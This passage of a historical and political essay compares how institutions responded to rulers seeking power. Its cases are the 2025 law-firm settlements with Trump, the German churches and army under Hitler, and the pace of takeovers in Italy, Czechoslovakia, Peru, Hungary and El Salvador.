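In the spring of 2025 large American law firms faced a similar decision, but in a country with independent courts. President Donald Trump issued executive orders against firms whose clients, causes or former lawyers he disliked. The orders sought to suspend the lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and officials, and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firm, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

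| Firm | Order | Response | Firms settled by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March | Sued on 11 March | 0 |
| Paul Weiss | 14 March | Settled on 20 March | 1 |
| Jenner & Block | 25 March | Sued on 28 March | 2 |
| WilmerHale | 27 March | Sued on 28 March | 2 |
| Skadden | None | Settled on 28 March | 2 |
| Willkie Farr, Milbank | None | Settled on 1 and 2 April | 4 |
| Susman Godfrey | 9 April | Sued on 11 April | 9 |
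| Kirkland, Latham, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman, Cadwalader | None | Settled on 11 April | 9 |

Paul Weiss promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and Trump withdrew his order against the firm. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told his staff that the order could have destroyed the firm. He had hoped other firms would support it, but some tried to take its clients and lawyers instead. Eight more firms then settled before Trump issued any order against them. The nine deals totaled nearly $1 billion in free work, according to Bloomberg Government's *WilmerHale Wins Quick Ruling Against Trump's Executive Order*.

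A firm's dependence on government business did not by itself determine whether it sued or settled. WilmerHale sued even though 21 of its 25 largest clients were government contractors, according to its court filing (*Courts Grant TROs to Jenner & WilmerHale Against Trump Executive Orders*). Judges temporarily blocked key parts of Trump's executive orders against Jenner and WilmerHale on the same day that Skadden settled (Reuters, *Judges block Trump orders targeting two law firms as Skadden cuts deal*).

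All four firms that sued won in the district court in Washington between 2 May and 27 June. Judge John Bates wrote in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025) that the order openly targeted the firm for its causes, its clients and a lawyer it had once employed. By the last ruling, *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), every court that had considered such an order had found grave constitutional violations and permanently blocked it.

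The government appealed. On 2 March 2026 it told the court it would drop the case, but it changed its position within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. It argued that judges had encroached on the president's power to deal with racial discrimination and national security risks at certain firms (International Bar Association's *US presidency*). At the hearing on 14 May its lawyer said that courts could not review the loss of a security clearance, whatever the reason, even if it was a refusal to pay the president a $1 million bribe (Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026)).

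WilmerHale's lawyer, Paul Clement, called the order retaliation for the firm's clients and views. According to the Texas Lawbook, he also argued that the security concerns could not have been genuine, because the firms that settled had changed nothing except to promise free work. After the hearing, Bloomberg Government expected a ruling within weeks (*DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*). In a separate case, a judge let the American Bar Association challenge what it calls a policy of intimidation, finding that it had sufficiently argued that the orders and deals had chilled free speech (Bloomberg Government's *ABA's Trump 'Law Firm Intimidation' Suit Gets Greenlight* (2026)).

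The settlements look like a cascade, since one firm gave way, then another, then two more and then five. But they also had a common cause. On 17 March a federal agency had demanded details of the diversity programmes of 20 large firms, including several that later settled. Four of the last five firms announced their deals together, so none of the four had to stand out, much as Kaas had wanted for his deputies.

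The reason the settlements stopped is less clear. The court victories made refusal safer, and more than 500 firms openly supported Perkins Coie in a joint brief, although few of the largest signed. But judges had blocked parts of three orders before the last five firms settled. Trump also issued no further orders of this kind that spring, so the remaining firms may not have faced the same pressure.

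The firms that settled have done less free work than they promised. Kirkland & Ellis pledged $125 million of it but had provided nearly $12 million to the administration by November 2026, according to its lawyer (CBS News, *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million*, 2026). Scripps News' *Trump unsuccessfully pressured law firms to work for free* (2026) reports that Trump also tried and failed to get free work from a major firm on his renovation projects in Washington. The settlements may have had a larger effect through the cases these firms no longer take. Political Wire's *Law Firms That Capitulated to Trump Are On the Sidelines* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Karp used to give free advice to Norm Eisen, a leading legal opponent of Trump. Small firms have since taken on an outsize share of the cases against the administration (Law360, *Boutique Firms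 Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'*).

### What the models cannot predict

Nobody can observe an institution's threshold before it acts, and its past behaviour can be misleading. Given Karp's help to Eisen, few people would have expected Paul Weiss to settle first. Afterwards one can always choose thresholds that reproduce what happened, so the orderly sequence of settlements is weak evidence that the firms were following each other.

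Even a good survey of institutions would not solve this problem. In the ten-institution example, an error of two in D's threshold can make the difference between predicting three surrenders and predicting ten. People may also misstate how they would behave, or not know. Kuran expected revolutions to keep surprising people for much the same reason.

The models also don't specify how long each step takes. The same thresholds would produce the same result whether a step took a week, as it roughly did among the law firms, or several years. And the models leave out the government's choices. The German unions could not have used Granovetter's equation to predict whether Ley would wait for them to give way or send in the SA.

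## What the churches and the army kept, and for how long

The churches and the army outlasted most of the institutions that gave way in the spring of 1933. A year after Hitler took office, Catholic bishops still ran their dioceses and generals still chose their officers. But an organisation can control its own appointments, rules and money without acting as a check on the government, and most bishops and generals used this autonomy to protect their own organisations.

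### The Protestant church elections and the opposition

Nearly two thirds of Germans were Protestants. The German Christians, a movement founded in 1932 by pastors who supported the Nazis, wanted to merge the 28 regional churches into one national church. In May 1933 church leaders chose Friedrich von Bodelschwingh, a respected pastor who ran homes for disabled people, as its first Reich bishop. Hitler had wanted Ludwig Müller, a former naval chaplain. In June the Prussian government put a commissioner, August Jäger, in charge of the Protestant churches in Prussia, and Bodelschwingh resigned. After Hindenburg complained, the government withdrew Jäger in mid-July.

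On 14 July the government then recognised a constitution for the new national church and moved the church elections forward from September to 23 July, according to German History in Documents and Images. This left opponents nine days to campaign. On the eve of the vote, Hitler backed the German Christians in a radio speech.

The German Christians won about two thirds of the vote, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Ballot for the Church Elections in Berlin (July 23, 1933)*. *The 1933 German Protestant Church Elections* (1980) puts their share as high as 75 per cent in parts of the north and east. In the Old Prussian Union, the largest regional church, they gained control of seven of the eight provincial synods, or church parliaments. They also had a strong following in the parishes of the eighth province, Westphalia, but deliberately undemocratic rules kept them out of the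 higher synods there. The German Christians and the Nazi Party applied heavy pressure, and most historians have attributed the victory to it, but the movement had already won a third of the vote in the Old Prussian Union in late 1932, before Hitler was chancellor.

In September the Old Prussian Union's new majority barred people of Jewish descent from church office. Martin Niemöller, a pastor in the Berlin suburb of Dahlem, responded by founding the Pastors' Emergency League. Rossol and Ziemann note that he had voted for the Nazis in March. By January 1934 about 7,000 pastors had joined, more than a third of the total. They objected to the church excluding a small number of their colleagues, but not to the law that had removed Jews from the civil service.

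The opposition, now calling itself the Confessing Church, met at Barmen in May 1934 and adopted a declaration written mainly by the Swiss theologian Karl Barth. The declaration rejected the idea that Christians should find God's revelation in political events or leaders as well as in Christ. It also denied that the state could become the single order governing all of human life. This contradicted the Nazis' claim to total authority, but the declaration did not mention the camps or the persecution of Jews. BiblicalTraining's *Confessing Church* says the movement helped discredit Müller, by then Reich bishop, because he could not deliver the docile unity Hitler wanted.

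### The arrest and release of two bishops

In 1934 Müller set out to absorb the regional churches, with Jäger as his administrator. By October only Bavaria and Württemberg still held out, *Time* reported. In Württemberg, 95 per cent of the clergy had voted to support their bishop, Theophil Wurm. He told parishes not to pay church funds to Müller's commissioner, according to *German Church Dispute*, a newspaper report from Berlin.

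The police confined Wurm to his home. On 11 October, Jäger entered the church offices in Munich with secret policemen and deposed the Bavarian bishop, Hans Meiser, who was also put under house arrest. Wurm's supporters demonstrated every night, and thousands of people marched to Meiser's residence, according to *Violence Growing*, another press report. *The Arrest and Freeing of the Protestant Bishops of Württemberg and Bavaria* (Helmreich, 1969) also records that a delegation of farmers from Middle Franconia took their complaints to the state authorities in Munich. On 22 October, 850 clergymen met in Nuremberg, pledged loyalty to Meiser and demanded the recall of the commissioners.

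Hitler was also hearing about the dispute from abroad. In September the German embassy in London warned of its catastrophic effects, and according to a note on the report, he knew of the warning. In October the foreign minister, Neurath, sent the chancellery further reports. The Saar, a territory under the League of Nations, was due to vote in January 1935 on rejoining Germany, and a senior Protestant clergyman there had written to Hitler that the dispute was weakening Germany's position.

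Müller had arranged for his new bishops to swear loyalty to Hitler in late October. According to Time's *Reichsbischof v. Toothache*, Hitler excused himself because of a toothache, although he was well enough to receive the French ambassador. Jäger lost all his church posts, the police released the two bishops, and Hitler received them in Berlin on 30 October. Tens of thousands of Protestants defied a ban to welcome Meiser in Nuremberg (Taranaki Daily News, *Bishops Released*, 1934).

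The crowds' influence is hard to separate from the diplomats', because the foreign press was reporting on the crowds. Together they forced Hitler into a public retreat, which very few Germans managed after 1933. But the protesters wanted their bishops back, not a different government, and Müller kept his title. In May 1936 Wurm wrote to Neurath that his church had enjoyed relative peace since the autumn of 1934, a period in which the Nuremberg Laws deprived Jews of equal citizenship.

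### The Catholic bishops and the Concordat

Before 1933 the Catholic bishops had opposed the Nazis more firmly than the Protestant leaders had. By March 1931 all the Catholic bishops had condemned Nazism, and those in Bavaria had told priests to refuse the sacraments to active party members, according to *The Formulation of Nazi Policy towards the Catholic Church in Bavaria* (Cahill, 1967). The bishops also recommended the Catholic parties before the election of 5 March 1933. On 28 March, five days after Hitler had promised the Reichstag to respect the churches' rights, they withdrew their general prohibitions but kept their condemnation of particular Nazi errors.

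This change of position had a precedent in 1892, when Pope Leo XIII advised French Catholics to accept the republic on the principle that a government of revolutionary origin becomes legitimate once it is established. Aretin (1966), in *Prälat Kaas, Franz von Papen und das Reichskonkordat von 1933*, thinks historians have paid this precedent too little attention. Leo's principle, however, applied only if the government's laws did not violate Catholic social teaching.

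The Vatican had wanted a treaty, or concordat, with the whole of Germany since about 1920, but no Reichstag majority would accept its terms on schools. After the Enabling Act, Hitler did not need one. Papen went to Rome in April 1933 with a draft from 1924. Aretin finds that neither the Vatican nor the German bishops made the first move that year, and names Papen and the Centre Party's leader, Ludwig Kaas, as the key figures. Kaas thought a treaty was more likely to restrain Hitler than the Centre Party was.

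Papen and Cardinal Eugenio Pacelli, the Vatican's secretary of state, signed the treaty on 20 July. The table is based on *Reich Concordat between the Holy See and the German Reich*, from German History in Documents and Images.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Worship and internal affairs | Church free to practise and to govern itself |
| Communication | Pope, bishops and believers free to correspond and publish on spiritual matters |
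| Schools and income | Catholic schools and church taxes guaranteed |
| New bishops | Vatican asks the Reich governor about political objections, but he has no veto |
| Bishops' oath | Loyalty to the Reich, and a duty to make the clergy respect the government |
| Associations | Protection only for religious, cultural and charitable ones, and others outside party politics |
| Clergy | No membership of, or work for, political parties |

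The treaty left the list of protected associations to a later agreement, which let officials act against any whose status was unsettled. A secret annex set out what priests would do if Germany introduced conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited.

Hitler told his cabinet on 14 July that a few months earlier he would not have thought the terms of the treaty with the Vatican possible. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Excerpt from the Minutes of a Conference of Reich Ministers*, he said that the Centre Party's dissolution became final only with the treaty, because the Vatican was withdrawing priests from party politics. He added that Germany could correct any shortcomings in the treaty later, when its position abroad was better.

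In Bavaria, complaints about violence, arrests of priests and the confiscation of church property continued after the Concordat was signed. In November 1933 the Bavarian bishops wrote an appeal recommending a yes vote in the plebiscite on leaving the League of Nations, but they declared themselves neutral in the Reichstag election held the same day and criticised breaches of the Concordat. The bishops could still write such criticism, but the Bavarian government banned the appeal, and the state radio then broadcast only the part that recommended a yes vote.

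In March 1937 Pope Pius XI condemned the breaches and the regime's racial ideology in an encyclical. Priests read it aloud in every Catholic parish, and a new wave of persecution followed, according to *Encyclical of Pope Pius XI on the Church and the German Reich* (German History in Documents and Images). No other organisation in Germany could still have criticised the government before millions of people on the same morning.

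### The army's bargain

On 3 February 1933 Hitler addressed the army's commanders over dinner at the home of their chief, Kurt von Hammerstein. According to notes by one of the guests, General Curt Liebmann, Hitler promised rearmament and conscription and talked of conquering living space in the east. He also said that the army would stay above party politics and would not merge with the SA, and that Nazi organisations, not soldiers, would carry on the struggle inside Germany.

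This offer suited officers who disliked the republic and did not want to fight other Germans. They only had to stand aside, and they did so in March when Minister-President Held of Bavaria appealed to the army in Munich. Officers also volunteered concessions to keep Hitler's favour. In February 1934 Blomberg, the defence minister, extended the civil service law's racial clause to the armed forces, which then dismissed about 70 men. One colonel, Erich von Manstein, objected in writing.

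By then the SA vastly outnumbered the army, and its leader, Röhm, wanted to replace the professional army with a people's army. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Röhm Purge*, army leaders said they would let the government stay in power only if the SA was eliminated, and they threatened to impose martial law. Hitler hesitated because he knew Röhm was not planning a coup.

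The killings lasted from 30 June to 2 July 1934. The SS shot Röhm and most of the SA's leaders, along with conservatives and old enemies of Hitler, including two of Papen's aides. Historians have identified 90 victims by name and think there were about 100. The police took more than 1,100 other people into protective custody. On 3 July the cabinet passed a law declaring the murders legal.

Two of the dead were generals, the former chancellor Schleicher and his associate Ferdinand von Bredow. The SS also killed Schleicher's wife. The army had supplied the SS with weapons and transport, and Blomberg publicly praised Hitler's action. In June the commanders had been strong enough to make Hitler destroy the leadership of his own paramilitary force, which was the army's rival, but they then accepted the murders of Schleicher and Bredow.

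Hindenburg died on 2 August, and soldiers throughout Germany swore a new oath the same day. They had sworn loyalty to the constitution under the republic, and to the people and country since late 1933. Now they promised "unconditional obedience" to Hitler by name (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Soldiers swear an oath of loyalty to Hitler*). The leaders of the armed forces had written the oath, and the law requiring it followed on 20 August.

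The army kept control of its own promotions and training for another three and a half years. In November 1937 Blomberg and the army's commander, Werner von Fritsch, questioned Hitler's plans for war. In January 1938 Göring showed Hitler a police file on Blomberg's new wife, who had once posed for pornographic photographs, and Blomberg had to resign. Fritsch lost his post over a false accusation of homosexuality from a blackmailer who had confused him with a cavalry captain named Frisch. On 4 February Hitler took personal command of the armed forces and retired or transferred dozens of senior officers, and no general resisted. A military court cleared Fritsch in March, but Hitler had already replaced him.

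### Why these bodies were harder to absorb

| | Protestant churches | Catholic Church | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Chosen mostly through elected synods | Bishops appointed with Rome's approval | Career officers |
| Income | Church taxes | Church taxes | State budget |
| Following | Nearly two thirds of Germans | About a third | 100,000 soldiers |
| Foreign ties | Churches in Britain and Scandinavia | Vatican | Few |
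| Use to Hitler | National unity, the Saar vote | Prestige abroad | Rearmament and war |

The free trade unions had leaders, money and members and still lost everything in a morning, so these were not enough to protect an organisation. Elections made the Protestants more vulnerable, because Nazi supporters could vote their way into the synods but not into the Catholic hierarchy.

Two other differences mattered more. Hitler needed the army to plan a war and the pope to agree to a treaty, and he could not easily have got either by sending stormtroopers to occupy barracks and bishops' palaces. The churches' followers were also hard to portray as enemies of the nation. Middle Franconia, for example, was one of the strongest Nazi regions in Germany, and some of the people who took petitions supporting the bishops to Berlin were local Nazi leaders.

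### Whether silence preserved autonomy

The churches and the army may have kept their autonomy by giving up their role as checks. Hitler's offer to the generals and the Concordat's ban on party politics both fit this pattern. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *Resistance out of Christian Faith* says that Protestants who took a political stand against the regime had no hope of support from their church. In 1936 leaders of the Confessing Church's more radical wing sent Hitler a memorandum criticising the camps and hatred of Jews. After the foreign press published it, they distanced themselves from Friedrich Weissler, an employee of Jewish descent suspected of leaking it, who died in a concentration camp the next year.

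Silence protected the autonomy of the army and the Catholic Church for only a few years. The army lost its independence in 1938 despite its oath, and by 1939 the government had closed most Catholic schools and youth organisations despite the Concordat. The Protestants of Bavaria and Württemberg kept their bishops because they had protested. The autonomy that survived made some later resistance possible. The officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 could plan a coup because they still commanded troops and staffs, although many other officers refused to join, citing their oath.

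The clearest case of a church acting as a check came in 1941. Since early 1940 doctors and officials had been gassing patients from psychiatric hospitals and homes for disabled people. Bishop Wurm protested in a letter to Frick in July 1940, without success. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, described the killings in a sermon, called them murder and said he had reported them to the police. People copied it and passed it around the country. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang Galen, but Goebbels feared losing the support of Westphalia's Catholics during the war.

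On 24 August 1941 Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of patients, after about 70,000 deaths. Historians disagree about how much Galen's sermon influenced his decision, since the programme had roughly reached its original target and relatives were already uneasy. Staff went on murdering children, and soon adults as well, with drugs and starvation, and probably killed more patients after the halt than before it. Galen had exposed the killings and probably helped to stop the gassing, their most visible form. He went unpunished, but the authorities executed several clergymen who had circulated his sermons.

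In December 1941 the first train carrying Jews from Münster left for Riga. Galen did not protest in public, and the Catholic bishops never spoke about the deportations as plainly as he had about the killing of patients. In August 1945 they acknowledged that many Catholics had known of the regime's crimes and tolerated them or taken part, according to German History in Documents and Images' *German Bishops at Fulda*.

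## Why some seizures of power take months and others years

Dawsey (2026), in *Hitler's First Six Months in Power*, counts 166 days from Hitler's appointment to the one-party law. Mussolini took about four years to shut out his opponents in Italy, and the king could still dismiss him after that. Other rulers have closed a parliament overnight but left rival parties alone, so a fair comparison has to track each institutional check separately.

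### A common measure

The clock starts on the day the ruler becomes head of government. It stops separately for each of four checks:

- Parliament is lost when it can no longer reject the ruler's laws, because he has closed it, bypassed it or filled it with enough supporters to change the constitution.
- The courts are lost when the ruler's side has chosen most judges of the highest court, or has taken political cases away from ordinary judges.
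- The press is lost when no widely read outlet can criticise the ruler without facing closure.
- Rival parties are lost when none can lawfully compete in an election.

The table gives the time to each loss in months. The last column is the interval between the first loss and the last.

| Country | Took office | Parliament | Courts | Press | Parties | First to last loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
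| Germany | 30 Jan 1933 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Italy | 31 Oct 1922 | 17 | 49 | 48 | 48 | 32 |
| Czechoslovakia | 2 Jul 1946 | 20 | 27 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Peru | 28 Jul 1990 | 20 | 20 | Not lost | Not lost | 0 |
| Hungary | 29 May 2010 | 0 | 35 | Not lost | Not lost | 35 |
| El Salvador | 1 Jun 2019 | 23 | 23 | Not lost | Not lost | 0 |

Germany took eight months by this measure rather than five and a half, because the Editors' Law did not come until October 1933. It was still the fastest of the three countries that lost all four checks. In four of the six countries, the losses came within seven months of each other, while in Italy and Hungary they were spread over almost three years.

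### Italy, 1922 to 1928

When Fascist squads marched on Rome in October 1922, Prime Minister Luigi Facta had enough soldiers to stop them. He drafted a martial law decree, but King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign it and made Mussolini prime minister instead. The Fascists held only 35 of the 535 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, so Mussolini governed in coalition with liberals, nationalists and Catholics, but he kept the interior ministry for himself.

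Italy's parliament was the first check to collapse, through a law it had passed itself. In July 1923 the Chamber voted by 223 to 123 for the Acerbo law, which gave two thirds of the seats to the leading list if it won at least a quarter of the vote. Many liberals supported the law, and some later stood on the government's list, which won about 65 per cent of the vote in April 1924 after a violent campaign.

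In June 1924 Fascists murdered Giacomo Matteotti, a Socialist deputy who had denounced the conduct of the election. Most opposition deputies walked out of the Chamber and waited for the king to dismiss Mussolini, but the king did not. At the end of December, commanders of the Fascist militia pressed Mussolini to act. On 3 January 1925 he told the Chamber that he took responsibility for everything that had happened and dared it to impeach him.

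A law of December 1925 made Mussolini answerable only to the king. After an attempt on his life in October 1926, the government dissolved the opposition parties, closed their newspapers and created a special tribunal for political crimes. From May 1928, voters could only accept or reject a single list of candidates.

The king could have stopped Mussolini in 1922 by signing Facta's martial law decree, or in 1924 by dismissing him after Matteotti's murder shook even some of his allies. The liberals could have stopped him in 1923 by voting against the Acerbo law.

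### Czechoslovakia, February 1948

The Communist leader Klement Gottwald became prime minister lawfully in July 1946, after his party won 38 per cent of the vote in a free election. His cabinet had nine Communists and seventeen other ministers. As in Prussia in 1933, one of the leader's own men ran the police, in this case the Communist Václav Nosek, who had been interior minister since April 1945.

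By the summer of 1947 the Communists were losing support, and most people expected them to do badly in the May 1948 election. In February 1948 the cabinet voted to make Nosek reinstate eight non-Communist police officers. He refused, and twelve ministers resigned in protest. They assumed that President Edvard Beneš would reject their resignations and that Gottwald would have to give way.

The non-Communist ministers who resigned from the Czechoslovak government in February 1948 were treating the dispute as an ordinary cabinet crisis. The Communists armed a workers' militia, sent police into Prague, occupied the ministries of those who had resigned and threatened a general strike. "Action committees" took over other parties' offices and newspapers. The defence minister, Ludvík Svoboda, kept the army in barracks. On 25 February President Beneš, who was ill and feared both civil war and Soviet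 intervention, accepted the resignations and appointed the government that the Communist prime minister, Klement Gottwald, wanted.

Parliament and the press lost their independence within days. In March the deputies, who had been freely elected two years earlier, endorsed the new government by 230 votes to none. On 30 May voters received a single list of candidates, and in October a new State Court took over political trials.

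Beneš had the best chance of stopping Gottwald. The historian John Grenville thought that the Communists could not have formed a government if Beneš had held firm. The twelve ministers who resigned had made his position harder. They were less than half the cabinet and the Social Democrats had not joined them, so the government did not fall and Gottwald stayed in charge of it.

### Peru, April 1992

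Alberto Fujimori, an agronomist with almost no party organisation, won Peru's presidency in 1990. His party held less than a fifth of the seats in the lower house. The country faced hyperinflation and an insurgency by the Maoist group Shining Path, and Congress had begun to limit his powers to legislate by decree.

On the night of 5 April 1992, Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Soldiers surrounded both and occupied several newsrooms. He had no legal power to do this, so his decree suspended every constitutional provision that conflicted with it. Congress swore in his vice-president, Máximo San Román, as the lawful president, but no soldiers or officials obeyed him.

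The army's commanders could have stopped Fujimori by refusing to move. Most Peruvians would probably have disapproved, since polls that month showed large majorities in favour of closing Congress. Foreign governments had more influence. Several suspended aid, and in May Fujimori promised the Organization of American States that he would hold elections. In November his alliance won about 49 per cent of the vote and 44 of the 80 seats in a new congress, in an election that one of the largest opposition parties boycotted. Opposition parties and critical newspapers remained legal.

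### Hungary from 2010

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. Two thirds of the deputies could amend the constitution, so from his first day in office parliament could not check him. He won this majority in a free election, under rules his opponents had also used.

Hungary's old constitution required four fifths of the deputies to agree on how to write a new one, but two thirds could repeal that requirement, and they did so in July 2010. The government amended the constitution twelve times in its first year, then replaced it in April 2011.

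Fidesz took longer to gain control of the Constitutional Court. After the court struck down a retroactive tax in 2010, parliament removed most tax and budget laws from its jurisdiction. Parliament then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats and later vacancies with its own choices. These appointees formed a majority by spring 2013. The government also cut the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled this discriminatory in November 2012, but by then many of the senior posts had new occupants. Over the following years, businessmen friendly to Orbán bought much of the press, although some critical outlets survived.

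The Constitutional Court might have stopped Orbán by rejecting the early amendments, but in July 2011 it held that it could review only how parliament had passed an amendment, not its content. The European Union could have withheld money, but it did not do so on a large scale until 2022.

### Hungary's election of April 2026

Opposition parties stayed legal under Orbán, and one of them, Péter Magyar's Tisza, defeated him in the election of 12 April 2026. It won 141 of the 199 seats, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). Sadurski (2026) notes in *Special Feature* that this was about 70 per cent of the seats for 54 per cent of the vote, almost exactly what Fidesz had received in 2022. The electoral system that had magnified Orbán's victories gave his opponent enough seats to rewrite the constitution.

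Magyar became prime minister on 9 May. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past terms, which in practice bars Orbán from returning (OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026)). On 13 July it passed a further amendment to remove President Tamás Sulyok, widely seen as an Orbán loyalist (ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026)). Sulyok signed it five days later. The amendment also makes constitutional judges retire at 70 and limits members of parliament to 12 years (The Straits Times' *Hungary’s Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026)).

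Magyar had been in office for ten weeks. *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (OSW, 2026) attributes his speed to his constitutional majority and high public trust, and says he aims to restore the rule of law. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls the removal of Sulyok and of Péter Polt, who headed the Constitutional Court, dangerous but necessary. *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) reports broad support for the changes and warnings of a backlash.

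There is a reasonable case for the removals, since Orbán's appointees could otherwise have obstructed an elected government for years. But an amendment that ends one named man's term sets a precedent for the next party with two thirds of the seats. Whether Magyar leaves behind courts that can rule against him will show more about his aims than how fast he removed Orbán's allies.

### El Salvador from May 2021

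Nayib Bukele became president in June 2019 with few supporters in the Legislative Assembly. In February 2020 he entered the chamber with armed soldiers to demand approval of a security loan, but he left without dissolving the assembly. A year later his party won 56 of the 84 seats, exactly two thirds.

On 1 May 2021, its first day in session, El Salvador's new Assembly dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. The judges ruled that evening that their dismissal was unconstitutional, but the police escorted their replacements into the building. In September the new judges allowed President Bukele to run for a second consecutive term, which earlier rulings had forbidden.

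The police could have stopped this by keeping the replacements out, but their director answered to the president. The United States criticised the dismissals and later imposed sanctions on individual officials, with little effect. In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, the Assembly declared a state of emergency that it has kept extending. Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote, and in 2025 the Assembly abolished presidential term limits.

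### Armed movements and control of the police

The next table shows which of the suggested causes were present when the first check fell.

| Condition | Germany | Italy | Czechoslovakia | Peru | Hungary | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own armed movement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Control of the police | In most of the country | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency powers used | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
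| Two thirds of parliament | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acute crisis | Yes | Fading | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Majority support | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Divided opponents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a ruler had his own armed movement does not explain how fast the takeover went. Mussolini had one and took four years, while Fujimori and Bukele had none and disabled two checks in a day. It corresponds much better to how far the takeover went, since the three rulers with armed movements eliminated all four checks and the three without them left rival parties legal. A party militia can occupy hundreds of local offices and newsrooms, which few regular armies want to do. But all three armed movements date from before 1950 and belonged to parties that openly wanted sole rule, so ideology may explain the difference equally well.

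All six rulers controlled the police, so that control can't explain the differences in pace, though it may still be a necessary condition. It mattered most in Germany, Italy and Czechoslovakia, where the ruler's party had a minority of cabinet seats, because it let him act without his coalition partners' consent. Hitler's and Gottwald's partners had accepted the arrangement at the start and objected only when it was too late to reverse.

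### Emergency powers and supermajorities

Only Germany lost its first institutional check through an existing emergency power, Article 48 of the constitution. This probably explains much of why Hitler consolidated power faster than Mussolini. Both led coalitions, served under a head of state and had a militia. Hitler had a decree suspending basic rights within a month of taking office. Mussolini got only a year of special powers over taxes and administration, and gained further powers only after a new electoral law, an election and several attempts on his life.

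But Gottwald and Fujimori moved quickly without any emergency clause, so such a clause can speed up a seizure of power but isn't required. In El Salvador, the state of emergency came ten months after the court lost its independent judges, so the Assembly could declare it without fear of being overruled. It made Bukele's rule much harsher, with more than 80,000 arrests.

A legislative supermajority lets a ruler act quickly and lawfully, or nearly so, but he may still move slowly. Orbán and Bukele both had two thirds of the seats, popular support and control of the police. Bukele's party replaced the constitutional judges in one evening, while Fidesz took almost three years to get a majority on Hungary's constitutional court. Magyar's ten weeks show that Hungary's rules allowed much greater speed, so something other than the number of seats must have slowed Orbán.

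### Crisis, popularity and divided opponents

Crises helped leaders seize power quickly in Germany and Peru, where many people accepted drastic measures against Communists and insurgents. They mattered less elsewhere. Italy's worst strikes were over before Mussolini took office, and El Salvador's murder rate had been falling for several years before May 2021. In Czechoslovakia, the Communists had largely created the political crisis themselves by packing the police.

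Popularity seems to affect the method more than the speed. Fujimori, Orbán and Bukele could expect to win elections, so they had less reason to ban their rivals. Gottwald acted in February 1948 partly because he expected to lose the May election. An unpopular ruler facing a deadline may therefore move faster than a popular one. Hitler also fell short of a majority in the March 1933 election, and within four months no other party existed.

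Divisions among opponents are the weakest explanation for the difference in speed, because they were present in every case and can be found in almost any opposition after it has lost. It is easier to test what happens when opponents unite. In Hungary in 2022, most opposition parties ran a joint candidate and lost badly. In 2026, a single new party attracted most of those parties' voters and won. This suggests that agreement among party leaders is not enough, although four more years of economic trouble and corruption scandals also hurt Fidesz.

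### Foreign governments and the choice of a slow method

The Soviet Union supported Gottwald, who turned down an offer of Soviet troops. He did not need them, because the possibility that they might come was enough to frighten Beneš. In Peru, foreign governments opposed the seizure of power, but only after it had happened. Their pressure did not save the old Congress, but it helped force Fujimori to hold elections within eight months.

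Foreign constraint is also the most plausible reason Orbán moved more slowly against the courts. Hungary belonged to the European Union, which provided several per cent of its national income. Dismissing the whole Constitutional Court in a day would have made it hard for other governments to keep paying. In 2012 Orbán told supporters that diplomacy with Brussels required a "peacock dance", in which one appears to accept proposals while rejecting them. El Salvador had no comparable source of money that depended on how it treated its judges.

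This supports the idea that some rulers choose a slow method because it provokes less resistance. Each Hungarian measure resembled something in another democracy, such as a retirement age or a larger court, so foreign critics had to explain why the combination was dangerous. Still, it is hard to tell whether a ruler chose to move slowly or had to. Orbán moved quickly on some things, replacing the entire constitution in eleven months. He may have waited for judicial vacancies because he was in no danger of losing office and the delay did him little harm.

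Mussolini's slowness looks less deliberate. He hesitated for half a year after Matteotti's murder, apparently unsure what he could get away with, and acted only when his own militia pressed him.

The cases suggest that two conditions matter most for speed. The first is somebody with the authority or the weapons to remove an obstacle at once, such as a president who signs a decree or generals who obey an illegal order. The second is a reason to act quickly, such as an election the ruler expects to lose. Peru in 1992 had both, if Congress's attempts to restrict Fujimori count as a reason to act quickly. El Salvador had only the first, so the second is not essential.

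### How today's declines compare

Six cases are too few to show what is typical. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, provides much broader data by asking thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of features of democracy. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and limits on the executive.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries in which democracy was declining in 2025. Most large declines in recent years have taken about a decade. Hungary's democracy score fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, the largest drop among countries whose decline did not follow a recent period of democratisation. El Salvador's score fell so steeply between 2019 and 2021 that Nord and colleagues find few comparable cases apart from military coups.

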